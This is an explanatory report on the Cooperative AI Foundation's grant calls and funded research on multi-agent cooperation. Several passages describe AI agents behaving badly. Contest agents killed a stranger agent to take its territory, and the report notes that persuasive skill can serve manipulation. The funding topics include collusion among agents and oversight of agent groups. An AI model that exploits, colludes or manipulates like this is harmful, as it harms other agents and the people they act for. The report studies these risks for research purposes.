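# The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant calls and the research they funded

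## What the Cooperative AI Foundation funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is an English charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, and among the people and organisations for whom those systems act. The research concerns what happens when capable systems with different goals interact, such as two software agents negotiating a contract or two systems advising rival governments in a crisis. Even if each system does exactly what its owner wants, the joint result may be bad for everyone. The Foundation also supports doctoral students and runs summer schools, retreats and contests. It had an average of six employees in 2024, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*.

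### Origin and funder

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper, set out an early agenda for the field and grouped the abilities that cooperation requires into four categories. Agents need to understand one another's beliefs, incentives and capabilities. They need to communicate, which includes building a shared language and overcoming mistrust. They need commitments that hold even when an agent would benefit from breaking them, and they need institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems.

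Allan Dafoe and colleagues announced the charity a year later, on 4 May 2021, in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The Cooperative AI Foundation reported at its launch that its money came from a $15 million commitment by the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The center is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

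The Foundation receives its funding in yearly instalments. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. A year later the trustees recorded a commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The two sums were equal at the exchange rate of the time, so the entries almost certainly describe one pledge under two of the funder's names. The 2024 instalment of $3.0 million made up nearly all of that year's income of £2,368,177. The Foundation therefore depends on a single backer, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, has sat on its board since June 2025. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University chairs the board, whose other members include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind.

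### Mixed motives and the prisoner's dilemma

The Foundation bases most of its funding choices on an idea from game theory, the mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and each player's points depend on both choices. The row player's points come first in each cell.

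| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points each they would get by cooperating. They share an interest in escaping mutual defection, but their interests also conflict because each would gain by being the only one to defect.

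Building an agent that always cooperates is a flawed remedy because it gives every partner a reason to defect. Over ten rounds, two such agents earn 30 points each, but a partner that always defects earns 50 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It also earns 30 points with a copy of itself, but a constant defector gets only 14 points against it, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. That is less than half of the 30 points the defector would have earned by cooperating throughout.

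The Foundation makes the same distinction between cooperativeness and altruism in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, part of its 2025 call for proposals. It wants agents whose dispositions lead to mutual benefit even when some other agents try to exploit them. It argues that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that rivals could easily exploit, so research that produced one would have little practical effect.

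### What falls outside the scope

The Foundation's focus on conflicting goals also explains much of what it turns away. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation said it considers the most important cooperation failures to be those between agents with different objectives. Work on agents that share one goal therefore scores low on impact. Such agents can still fail, for instance by misreading one another's signals, but none gains from another's loss.

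The Foundation generally does not consider the alignment of one AI system with one person either, even though that problem technically involves two agents. Eligible problems typically involve several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. The Foundation describes its focus as "AI for cooperation" rather than "cooperation for AI", its term for helping people cooperate to build AI. For example, a tool that helps hostile states reach a settlement could qualify, but a project to help AI developers agree on a common engineering standard normally would not.

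The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes commercially attractive work for a different reason. It judges research directions by their importance, their tractability (how readily the work can make progress) and their neglectedness, meaning that the work would probably not happen without its support. Research that promises patents or saleable results can usually find other money. The Foundation concedes that neglectedness is often hard to judge. For example, a company has a strong reason to pay for an agent that wins negotiations on its behalf, and much less reason to pay for research into whether both sides benefit, but the two projects might share most of their code.

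Applicants in 2025 also had to show that their results would matter for advanced AI, a term the Foundation uses to include systems of the next 10 to 20 years. The Foundation warned against theory with very restrictive assumptions and against studies that depend on temporary features of current models.

### The six research areas of the 2025 call

Within these limits, the Foundation listed six research areas, and every proposal had to fit at least one. It gave high priority to two of them, cooperation-relevant capabilities and cooperation-relevant propensities.

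A cooperation-relevant capability is something an AI system can do that affects cooperation, such as negotiating or making a credible promise. The Foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and says researchers have yet to define those skills fully. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it asked for definitions of these capabilities, ways to measure them in frontier systems, and explanations of how they arise in training. It also wanted to know what happens to cooperation when one agent is much more capable than another. Studies of causes had to aim at general conclusions. Showing that one model negotiates better after a particular course of training would not be enough unless it supported a wider claim.

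A propensity, by contrast, is what a system tends to do among the things it could do. The Foundation's examples include attachment to a particular idea of fairness, a wish for influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. The dilemma above shows why skill alone is not enough. If a player cares only about the gap between its own points and the other player's, it values mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, because the gap is zero in both. The players then no longer have a common interest, and negotiating skill cannot restore it. Other propensities can help or harm depending on the setting. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation by punishing defection, but two agents that both play it can keep retaliating against each other long after a single mistake.

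The Foundation asked how such tendencies arise and whether they survive further training towards some other target. It expected applicants to account for exploitability and to use existing benchmarks where these were precise enough. Applicants could work with large language models or with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment.

*Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* covers the case in which the agents stay selfish and something around them has to change. A fine shows the principle. If each defection in the dilemma costs the defector more than 2 points, cooperation becomes the better move whatever the other player does, since the lone defector's 5 falls below 3 and the mutual defector's 1 falls below 0. The hard part is to find someone who can impose the fine when the agents belong to different owners. The Foundation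 therefore sought work on:

- peer incentives, through which agents reward or sanction one another without a central authority;
- secure contracts between agents;
- opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses actions for their effect on what the others learn;
- mechanism design, the setting of rules under which self-interested parties produce a good outcome.

The foundation wanted these methods to work for language-model agents and, for mechanism design, for very large numbers of them. It ruled out projects where agents share rewards or where success depends on controlling how every agent is built. It did not prioritise auctions, a favourite subject of mechanism design. For peer incentives and opponent shaping, it preferred methods that lead to high social welfare if everyone adopts them, that give nobody a reason to drop them, and that still work when some agents never adopt them. The last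 condition is demanding, and it is the one most likely to be tested in real deployments.

*AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* covers AI tools for people whose interests conflict. The Foundation had in mind tools for making collective decisions, negotiating and designing institutions in high-stakes matters such as climate change, armed conflict and large-scale democracy. It listed many exclusions because this area drew many unsuitable applications. The AI system had to address the conflict of interests directly, which ruled out text summarisation, image analysis, general data analysis and most chatbots. The Foundation did not expect to fund work on cooperation between one person and one AI system, or on social media, self-driving cars or market efficiency, unless these served as test cases for a broader conclusion. It encouraged applicants to define a good outcome and to compare the tool's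 results with what people achieve without it.

*Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* concerns behaviours, goals and capabilities that appear only when many agents interact. For example, thousands of purchasing agents built on the same model might all make the same error at the same time, even though each had passed its tests. The Foundation wanted to know when such correlated failures and other destabilising dynamics occur, which network structures resist them, and whether agents that learn from each other's data come to share weaknesses or to collude. It expected this work to be difficult, and it required small simulations to come with an argument for why their results should hold in large systems of advanced agents.

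The remaining area, information asymmetries and transparency, covers failures that occur when the parties don't know each other's payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because both players know all the payoffs, which bargainers seldom do. A seller who would accept £40 and a buyer who would pay £60 can both gain from a sale, but each does better by misstating their limit, and the sale may collapse while they bluff. Revealing their limits can save the deal, though whoever does so first weakens their bargaining position. AI agents might have options that people lack, such as letting the other side inspect their code. The call's general limits also applied to this area, including the low priority of shared-goal problems and the exclusion of work with ready commercial backing.

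### The dual-use objection

Many of the skills in these areas are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful as well as good ends. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had already noted that a group might use its skill at cooperating to exclude others. The Foundation adds that an agent that understands others well can also deceive and manipulate them, and that an agent that can commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat.

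The dilemma gives a numerical example of the second danger. Suppose one player in a long series of rounds can make an irrevocable commitment. It announces that it will cooperate in half the rounds as long as the other player cooperates in all of them, and will otherwise defect permanently. The other player gives in, because it averages 1.5 points a round by doing so and about 1 by refusing. The extortionist averages 4. If it had instead committed to cooperate for as long as the other player did, both would have averaged 3.

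The Foundation's answer is "differential progress". It aims to advance the capabilities that raise social welfare across a wide range of environments faster than those that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others. This requires telling beneficial skills from harmful ones, but in the Foundation's own examples the same ability can be used for both. In such cases, how an agent tends to use the ability may matter more, which is one reason to study propensities alongside capabilities. However, a developer may be able to remove a tendency that another developer trained into a model.

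In 2025 the Foundation invited research on how far beneficial capabilities can be developed selectively, if at all, and favoured metrics that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. It also refused to fund work on incentives where it thought the added risk outweighed the benefit, but it gave no threshold for that judgement. In June 2026 it opened a stricter joint call of up to $10 million, announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The call's *Out-of-Scope Topics* include general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motive and all work on AI for human cooperation. The Foundation drew up that call with partners, so the narrower scope may not reflect its priorities alone.

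### How much the Foundation has awarded

By July 2025, the Foundation had published details of 17 research grants. Twelve appear in its December 2024 list and five in a July 2025 announcement.

| Currency | Twelve grants listed by December 2024 | Five further grants listed by July 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 2,722,119 | 364,681 | 3,086,800 |
| Pounds sterling | 176,370 | 74,344 | 250,714 |
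| Euros | 172,000 | 0 | 172,000 |
| Swedish kronor | 0 | 1,012,830 | 1,012,830 |

At round exchange rates ($1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro, ten kronor to the dollar), this comes to about $3.7 million, a quarter of the original $15 million commitment. This is a minimum because it excludes four 2025 grants that were unpublished at the time and does not reflect the later version of the Foundation's grants page, dated 20 April 2026.

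When the 2025 call opened, the Foundation's grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. The three largest, to Carnegie Mellon, to Stanford, and to Washington and Berkeley jointly, total $1.45 million, nearly half of the amount granted in dollars. The Foundation's funder, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, has also paid for some of the same work directly. The Foundation reported in its *Announcements* that its first major grant, $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, came with another $3 million from the Center. That $3 million is almost as much as all the dollar grants on the Foundation's list combined.

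The audited accounts give a different total, £2,852,565, because they cover different things. They record grants of £12,750 for the second half of 2022, £1,811,577 for 2023 and £1,028,238 for 2024. The Foundation had hoped to commit up to £1.57 million in 2024. The amount recorded for that year includes £278,142 for PhD fellowships and £69,077 for two outside programmes that train early-career researchers, none of which appears among the 17 published grants. The Foundation normally records a grant in the year it makes the offer, so these figures are largely money promised, not cash paid out. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* gives a lower figure for 2024, £750,100, because it counts only grants to institutions.

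One entry on the public list, for Cornell University, does not match the 2023 accounts. The accounts show £194,277, which is about $247,364 at the exchange rate implied by the Stanford entry. That is twice the $123,682 on the list. The list may give one year's share of a two-year grant. If so, the published dollar total should be $3,210,482.

The Foundation ended 2024 with reserves of £2,720,897, against a policy minimum of about £150,000.

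## How proposals are chosen, and how the calls changed from 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 call and its faults

In 2024 the Foundation set four deadlines for full research proposals, between January and October. It received just over 350 proposals and funded three, for about £660,000 in total. Two more, worth about £170,000 together, were still under revision in December. The Foundation had committed less than half of its grant budget for the year. According to its accounts, it ended the year with a surplus of £636,290, after a deficit of £374,531 in 2023.

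In its December 2024 post *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that a large majority of proposals fell outside its scope, even though it had deliberately described that scope as broadly as it could. Many of the rest did not match its priorities. A proposal within scope therefore had a better chance than the overall success rate of under 1%. If four in five were out of scope, for example, three of the remaining 70 or so would have succeeded, or roughly 4%.

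None of the three winning proposals was accepted as first submitted. One applicant revised and resubmitted, and the other two received conditional grants. The Foundation rejected several other applicants with promising ideas, offering encouragement and advice, but they never reapplied. It blamed its own communication for the mismatch between applications and its priorities. That is probably only part of the explanation. The field was small and the Foundation had done little outreach, so a clearer scope would deter unsuitable applicants but not necessarily attract more suitable ones.

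The Foundation's technical staff chose which proposals went to external review, and a committee of senior outside researchers then made the final recommendations. Trustees decided on grants above £50,000 and the executive team on smaller ones. Staff could not keep up with the number of proposals, so the Foundation hired contractors to help with the first reviews. It also had to find substitutes when committee members were unavailable. From the third round, the committee also checked the early rejections, which improved oversight but added about a week to the process.

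Most of the outside experts volunteered their time, and the Foundation's grants were not their main concern. Because the committee's membership changed between rounds, its members had little chance to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results. Staff spent many hours on proposals that were unlikely to succeed, passing doubtful cases on to the next stage and writing detailed comments for many of the applicants they rejected. Applicants often took any comment as encouragement and resubmitted work that the Foundation was very unlikely to fund in any form.

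### The two-stage process of 2025

For 2025 the Foundation replaced its broad invitation with a list of specific research areas and split the application in two:

1. The applicant submits a pre-proposal of up to two pages, not counting references, with an estimate of the budget and the project's length.
2. Staff and outside reviewers select a small number of applicants, whom the Foundation invites to write full proposals.
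3. These applicants receive detailed comments on the pre-proposal and later on the full proposal. They can reply and revise before the final decision.
4. Staff make the final recommendation. Outside advisers review both the shortlist and the recommendations, and may submit recommendations of their own.

In 2024 applicants received comments only with the decision, too late to fix a flaw that had led to rejection. Giving comments earlier responds to the Foundation's finding that good ideas often came in proposals that needed work. Having staff make the recommendations addresses accountability, because the same people now see every round. It also leaves the judgement to fewer people, which the outside committee had existed to prevent. The advisers' right to dissent partly guards against this.

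A standard project could last up to two years and had to start within a year of the deadline. The Cooperative AI Foundation set a minimum grant of £10,000 and no maximum, and applicants didn't need a doctorate or a university post. The foundation paid for research staff, computing, travel and publication. It also paid up to 10% of those direct costs for overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration.

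The new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for up to 12 months of work, done mainly by one person. The Foundation expected most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate. Reviewers judged these proposals on their merits and on how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career. The first grant on this track went to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University.

### The argument for more early rejections

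Although it could not find enough work to support, the Foundation also decided to reject proposals faster, knowing that it would lose some good ones. It argued that reviewers would do more good by spending the time saved on improving the strongest proposals. It expected to cut the effort spent on the early stages by about 40%, with very few mistaken rejections.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many good applications the faster screening rejects. Suppose ten of a year's applications could earn a grant with enough help, and three did under the old process. If faster screening wrongly rejects two of the ten, the other eight must produce three grants to match the old result, so their success rate has to rise from 30% to 37.5%. That seems achievable, given that all three winners in 2024 needed changes and several promising applicants gave up. If the screening rejects five,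 the rate has to double to 60%, which is much harder.

The argument therefore depends on how many good proposals are rejected at screening, which the Foundation had not measured. Reviewers' experience is poor evidence for its claim that exceptional proposals "tend to be easily identified", because reviewers seldom learn that they rejected one. The Foundation could have estimated the number by sending a random sample of rejected pre-proposals to full review, but it announced no such check. It did promise to be more lenient at the first stage about certain flaws, such as missing technical detail, which should save some proposals that the 2024 reviewers would have rejected.

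The Foundation no longer expects to tell applicants why they were rejected at the first stage. They waste less time because they have written only a short pre-proposal, but newcomers to the field, who most need an explanation, now have to work out the reasons from the published guidelines.

Early results suggest that the Cooperative AI Foundation is making more grants, though not necessarily spending more money. By July 2025 it had published three grants for projects starting that year and reported that four more were to come, compared with three in all of 2024. The three published grants totalled about £152,000, less than a quarter of the 2024 total. One of them paid for a scoping study at a peace research institute, so they may not all have come through the new process.

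The Foundation had also planned to hold two rounds a year instead of four, but the second round of 2025 almost certainly never took place. In July the Foundation promised new applications "in the near future", but in October its *Cooperative AI Research Grants* page still listed 18 January 2025 as the only deadline. In May 2026 the page for the 2025 call still mentioned only a first deadline, and the Foundation had not announced a second one on its blog.

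### Two invented applications under the 2025 rules

Suppose a researcher who finished her doctorate two years ago wants to spend 12 months studying spite in language models that negotiate. She works alone and needs £90,000 for her salary, computing and travel. Overhead at 10% brings the total to £99,000, so the project fits the early-career track, which has a limit of £100,000 including overhead. Her direct costs therefore cannot exceed about £90,900. Her university may want more than 10%. In a notice titled *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, Caltech told its researchers to arrange with their division how to account for its minimum overhead.

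Her topic falls in one of the two high-priority areas, and the Foundation's examples include spite. She still needs a way to tell spite from revenge. She might have two models bargain over 100 points and then, after the last round, let each give up one of its own points to destroy three of the other's. A purely self-interested model would never do this, because there is no later round in which the other model could respond. A vengeful model would do it to partners who had treated it badly, and a spiteful model would do it even to partners who had treated it fairly.

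The Cooperative AI Foundation expected to fund only studies that investigate causes and aim at general conclusions, so counting how often today's models choose this option would not be enough. The researcher could train copies of several models on negotiations that differ only in how often the parties accept a loss to hurt each other, then test whether the tendency carries over to new situations. She would also have to test whether copies that are no longer spiteful have become easy to exploit. Such a copy might never hurt anyone but accept 10 points out of 100 from every hard bargainer.

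She could describe all this in two pages and tick the box for the early-career track. If she reached the final stage, the trustees would decide, because £99,000 is above the £50,000 threshold. In 2025 the Foundation gave £74,344 to a similar project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, on how AI agents acquire goals such as spite.

Now suppose another applicant asks for the same sum to build a chatbot that advises farmers on when to plant and water their crops. The proposal fails on scope, even if the tool is useful and the applicant well qualified. The farmer wants a better harvest and the chatbot helps produce one, so there is no conflict of interest between them. The call also excludes most chatbots, including this one, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reported many unsuitable applications from agriculture and healthcare.

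A different farming project could qualify. If a hundred farms draw on the same underground water, each gains by pumping more, but all of them lose as the water level falls. A tool that helps the farmers negotiate a limit and keep to it would address that conflict. The applicant would still have to explain why the result matters beyond those farms, for example by showing that the method could help governments share rivers as the climate changes.

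### The joint call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Foundation and four partners opened a much larger call, offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds science and technology; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Schmidt Sciences managed the applications, which closed on 8 August.

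According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could choose between two funding tiers for projects of one to two years. Tier 1 offered up to $300,000 for pilot studies and other focused work. Tier 2 offered $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. The fund could cover ten projects at the Tier 2 maximum or 33 at the Tier 1 maximum. The Tier 2 maximum is about twice the largest grant the Foundation had made by the time of its 2025 call.

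The call had no early-career track. Companies could take part but not lead, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit organisation to manage the money. Schmidt Sciences pays the projects it funds one year at a time, depending on progress, and limits overhead to 10% of the whole award. A $1 million award can therefore include $100,000 in overhead, compared with about $90,900 under the Foundation's 2025 formula.

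Reviewers also considered "philanthropic fit", the partners' term for whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. For instance, a firm that sells purchasing agents has a strong incentive to stop them from overpaying. It has much less incentive to study how thousands of agents from rival firms might set off a price crash, because it would bear only part of the damage and could not prevent the crash alone. The Foundation's earlier criterion, neglectedness, covered whether similar work would happen anyway. Philanthropic fit also covers why it might not, and reviewers weighed it alongside scientific quality, cost and other criteria.

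Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four clusters. The first concerns testbeds, which are controlled environments for measuring and comparing the behaviour of AI agents. The partners call this the "first major bottleneck" because researchers cannot easily compare methods in the other clusters without realistic, repeatable tests. They want environments such as virtual marketplaces, where many advanced agents interact over long periods with tools, memory and limited budgets. Running thousands of the best models this way is expensive, and cheaper models may behave differently. The partners therefore invited work on small models trained to imitate large ones, and on using data from real deployments to find out when a simulation can be trusted.

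The agent networks cluster covers how the traits of individual agents shape the behaviour of a population. Researchers might study how one failure spreads to other agents, or whether a group develops abilities or goals that no member has alone. The partners also wanted usable definitions of a "collective agent", since some existing ones require more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out.

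Agent infrastructure means the shared systems that agents use to prove who they are, build reputations and make binding commitments. Here the partners preferred testing and strengthening existing systems to inventing new ones. Once many companies use a protocol, others benefit from using it too, so a safer replacement would be hard to get adopted. Methods designed for people may also fail for AI agents. For example, a bad reputation is a weak punishment if the owner can delete the agent and return with a copy under another name. The oversight cluster covers ways to detect, trace and limit harmful behaviour in groups of agents already in use.

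### What changed between the 2025 areas and the 2026 clusters

The Foundation's own pages describe six areas for 2025. Caltech's notice lists two more, collusion and security among multiple agents. The joint call absorbed both but treated the other areas very differently.

| Area in 2025 | Place in the 2026 joint call |
|---|---|
| Cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities | Agent networks, with a focus on effects across a population |
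| Incentives for AI agents to cooperate | Infrastructure and oversight |
| AI for human cooperation | Excluded |
| Collusion | Mainly oversight |
| Dynamic networks of agents | Agent networks and oversight |
| Information asymmetries and transparency | Mainly infrastructure |
| Multi-agent security | Agent networks and oversight |
| No separate area | Testbeds |

The study of spite shows how much the emphasis changed. The joint call welcomed research on how training affects an agent's tendency to cooperate, so the topic would still qualify. However, the partners excluded simple games unless the applicant had a credible way to extend the results to realistic populations of agents. They also excluded methods for making agents more cooperative that are tested only on single agents or pairs. The researcher would have to place her negotiators in something like a working market and measure what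 happens as the share of spiteful agents grows, which one person could hardly do in a year for £99,000.

Five organisations, including the Foundation, made these choices, and they based the call on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Foundation. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind explains that it took part because most safety tests examine models in isolation and could miss behaviour that emerges only in groups.

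The emphasis on testbeds probably reflects the Foundation's view too, since its trustees had already planned more work on multi-agent evaluations and benchmarks for 2025. The exclusion of human cooperation is weaker evidence of the Foundation's view. The partners said they left some topics out because other programmes were pursuing them, and the Foundation has stayed interested in human cooperation, publishing lessons from a workshop on AI for democracy in August 2026.

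The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Foundation had posted nothing about them by late October, and none of the partners appears to have named any recipients by early December.

### The PhD fellowship and the priorities for 2027

Doctoral students can apply to a separate fellowship. Its first intake was 16 fellows from 150 applications (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). Eight received full funding, and the other eight only the programme's other benefits. The second intake was 14 fellows from 240 applications. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports a 35% increase in applications, but 240 is 60% more than 150, so the Foundation must have counted the two years differently or made a mistake. Some of the 2026 fellows also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years.

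The 2027 fellowship is less generous. It provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or stipend, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. This suits students who already have funding for their degree. Applicants submit a CV and a two-page research proposal by 20 December 2026, and the Foundation aims to decide by the end of January.

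The Cooperative AI Foundation plans to refresh its research priorities in 2027, so the 2025 areas may be a poor guide to its next call. In a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Foundation wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that even its understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. Fernández Ashman's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, would start as chief executive in October 2026.

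## Funded projects that measure cooperation in AI agents

Seven of the 17 published grants funded projects that test how AI agents cooperate or study the skills and tendencies behind cooperation. At the round exchange rates used earlier, these grants add up to about $1.5 million, or two fifths of the published total.

| Lead researchers | Institution | Grant | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $134,175 | 2023–2024 |
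| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | University of Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 |
| Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 |
| Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 |
| Sophia Hatz | Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor | 2025–2026 |

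### The Melting Pot contest

Melting Pot is Google DeepMind's collection of simple video-game worlds for testing agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell's grant supported a contest built on it for NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes.

The contest used four worlds. In one of them, Clean Up, seven players collect rewards that dry up unless somebody cleans, which earns nothing. Entrants could train their agents in these worlds, but the final tests added unfamiliar agents that the organisers had trained to have particular habits, such as cleaning only while others clean (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). In some tests the entrant's agents were the majority and had to keep cooperating when the unfamiliar agents joined them.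 In others they were the minority and had to fit in with the other players' habits. Entrants didn't know in advance how many copies of their agent would play. The number matters because taking slightly too much may do no harm when one player does it, but can exhaust a shared resource when the whole group does.

Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which covered 51 unseen scenarios. Each team's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1 matched the organisers' best baseline method. Eight teams scored above 1.

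The winning team used handwritten rules rather than machine learning. It wrote a separate set for each world, including routines for telling its own side from strangers, and improved the rules by watching where they failed. Other strong competitors trained their agents by reinforcement learning with extra rewards designed for each world. One of them trained its agents as a team with a pooled reward.

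High-scoring entries often left the strangers worse off. In one recorded match, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The scoring encouraged this. Suppose the territory yields 30 points. If all three players share it equally, the entrant's agents average 10 points each. If they kill the stranger first, they average 15, but the total is still 30 and the stranger gets nothing. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their score did not count the strangers' welfare.

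Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. They had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between the two groups, but had not allowed for handwritten rules, which exploited it more. They also concluded that they should have ranked teams world by world, because the top two did very well in a few worlds and very badly in others. They recommended using several measures of welfare, including the effect on strangers. They still counted the entries that beat the baselines as evidence of progress towards more cooperative agents, but that evidence is weak given how some of those entries won.

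A later analysis of the same entries, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports that doubt. It estimated each entry's abilities from its results in scenarios that made different demands. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities.

### The Concordia Contest

The Foundation organised a successor contest in 2024 with Google DeepMind and several universities, replacing video games with conversation. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind simulator in which language-model agents state in words what they want to do and a "game master" program decides what happens. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation.

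The agents faced five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit and negotiating an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. In another, workers choose whether to strike. If enough do, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but each worker earns more in the meantime by staying at work. As in Melting Pot, the final tests used unfamiliar partners and scenarios.

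All teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They could change only the code around it, such as its memory or how it handled calculations. This stopped richer teams from winning with a better model, but the results come from a small model from 2024.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most distinguished the best entries from a baseline agent designed to act rationally. That is awkward for a funder concerned about dual-use skills, since manipulation also depends on persuasion.

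The Cooperative AI Foundation announced in March 2025 that 15 of the 25 entries beat its highest baseline. In the later paper, only five were significantly better than the rational agent. The two counts probably differ because many entries beat a baseline by too little to rule out chance. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the unseen ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The contest used only 14 unseen scenarios and one model, so it gives a rough picture of what such agents could do at the time.

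The format of the final round may also have affected behaviour, because the leading entries played against each other for rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon explains that ranking rewards spite, because an entrant can rise in the table by hurting a rival even if doing so earns no points. He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each entrant play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own group. Each entry then meets about half as many opponents, so the scores are less precise. He expects the problem of spite to be minor in simple games, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. The problem did not arise in Melting Pot, where entrants met only the organisers' agents and harmed them to take their resources.

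### Sharing a lake in GovSim

Kleiman-Weiner's project studies which norms emerge among self-interested agents and how communication helps sustain them. The Foundation's summary of the grant gives GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, as an example of the project's test environments. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim and lists the Foundation among several funders. Kleiman-Weiner was one of the paper's three joint first authors. The Foundation paid a further $34,147 for two trainee researchers under his supervision, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025).

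In the fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss the situation. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can therefore catch up to half the stock each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons each if they split the catch equally.

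If one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each, the 40 tons that remain grow to only 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must leave 50 tons the next month, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others gets 16 instead of 20. The group loses 10 tons in total. If all five agents catch 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the game ends.

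In "Cooperate or Collapse", Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could share a fishing lake, a pasture and a polluted river without ruining them. They ran each model five times on each resource. Several models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, emptied the lake in the first month of every run, for an average catch of 20 tons per agent. A group that fished sustainably would have caught 120 tons per agent over the full 12 months.

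| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

When the researchers prevented the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could communicate, they agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable catch.

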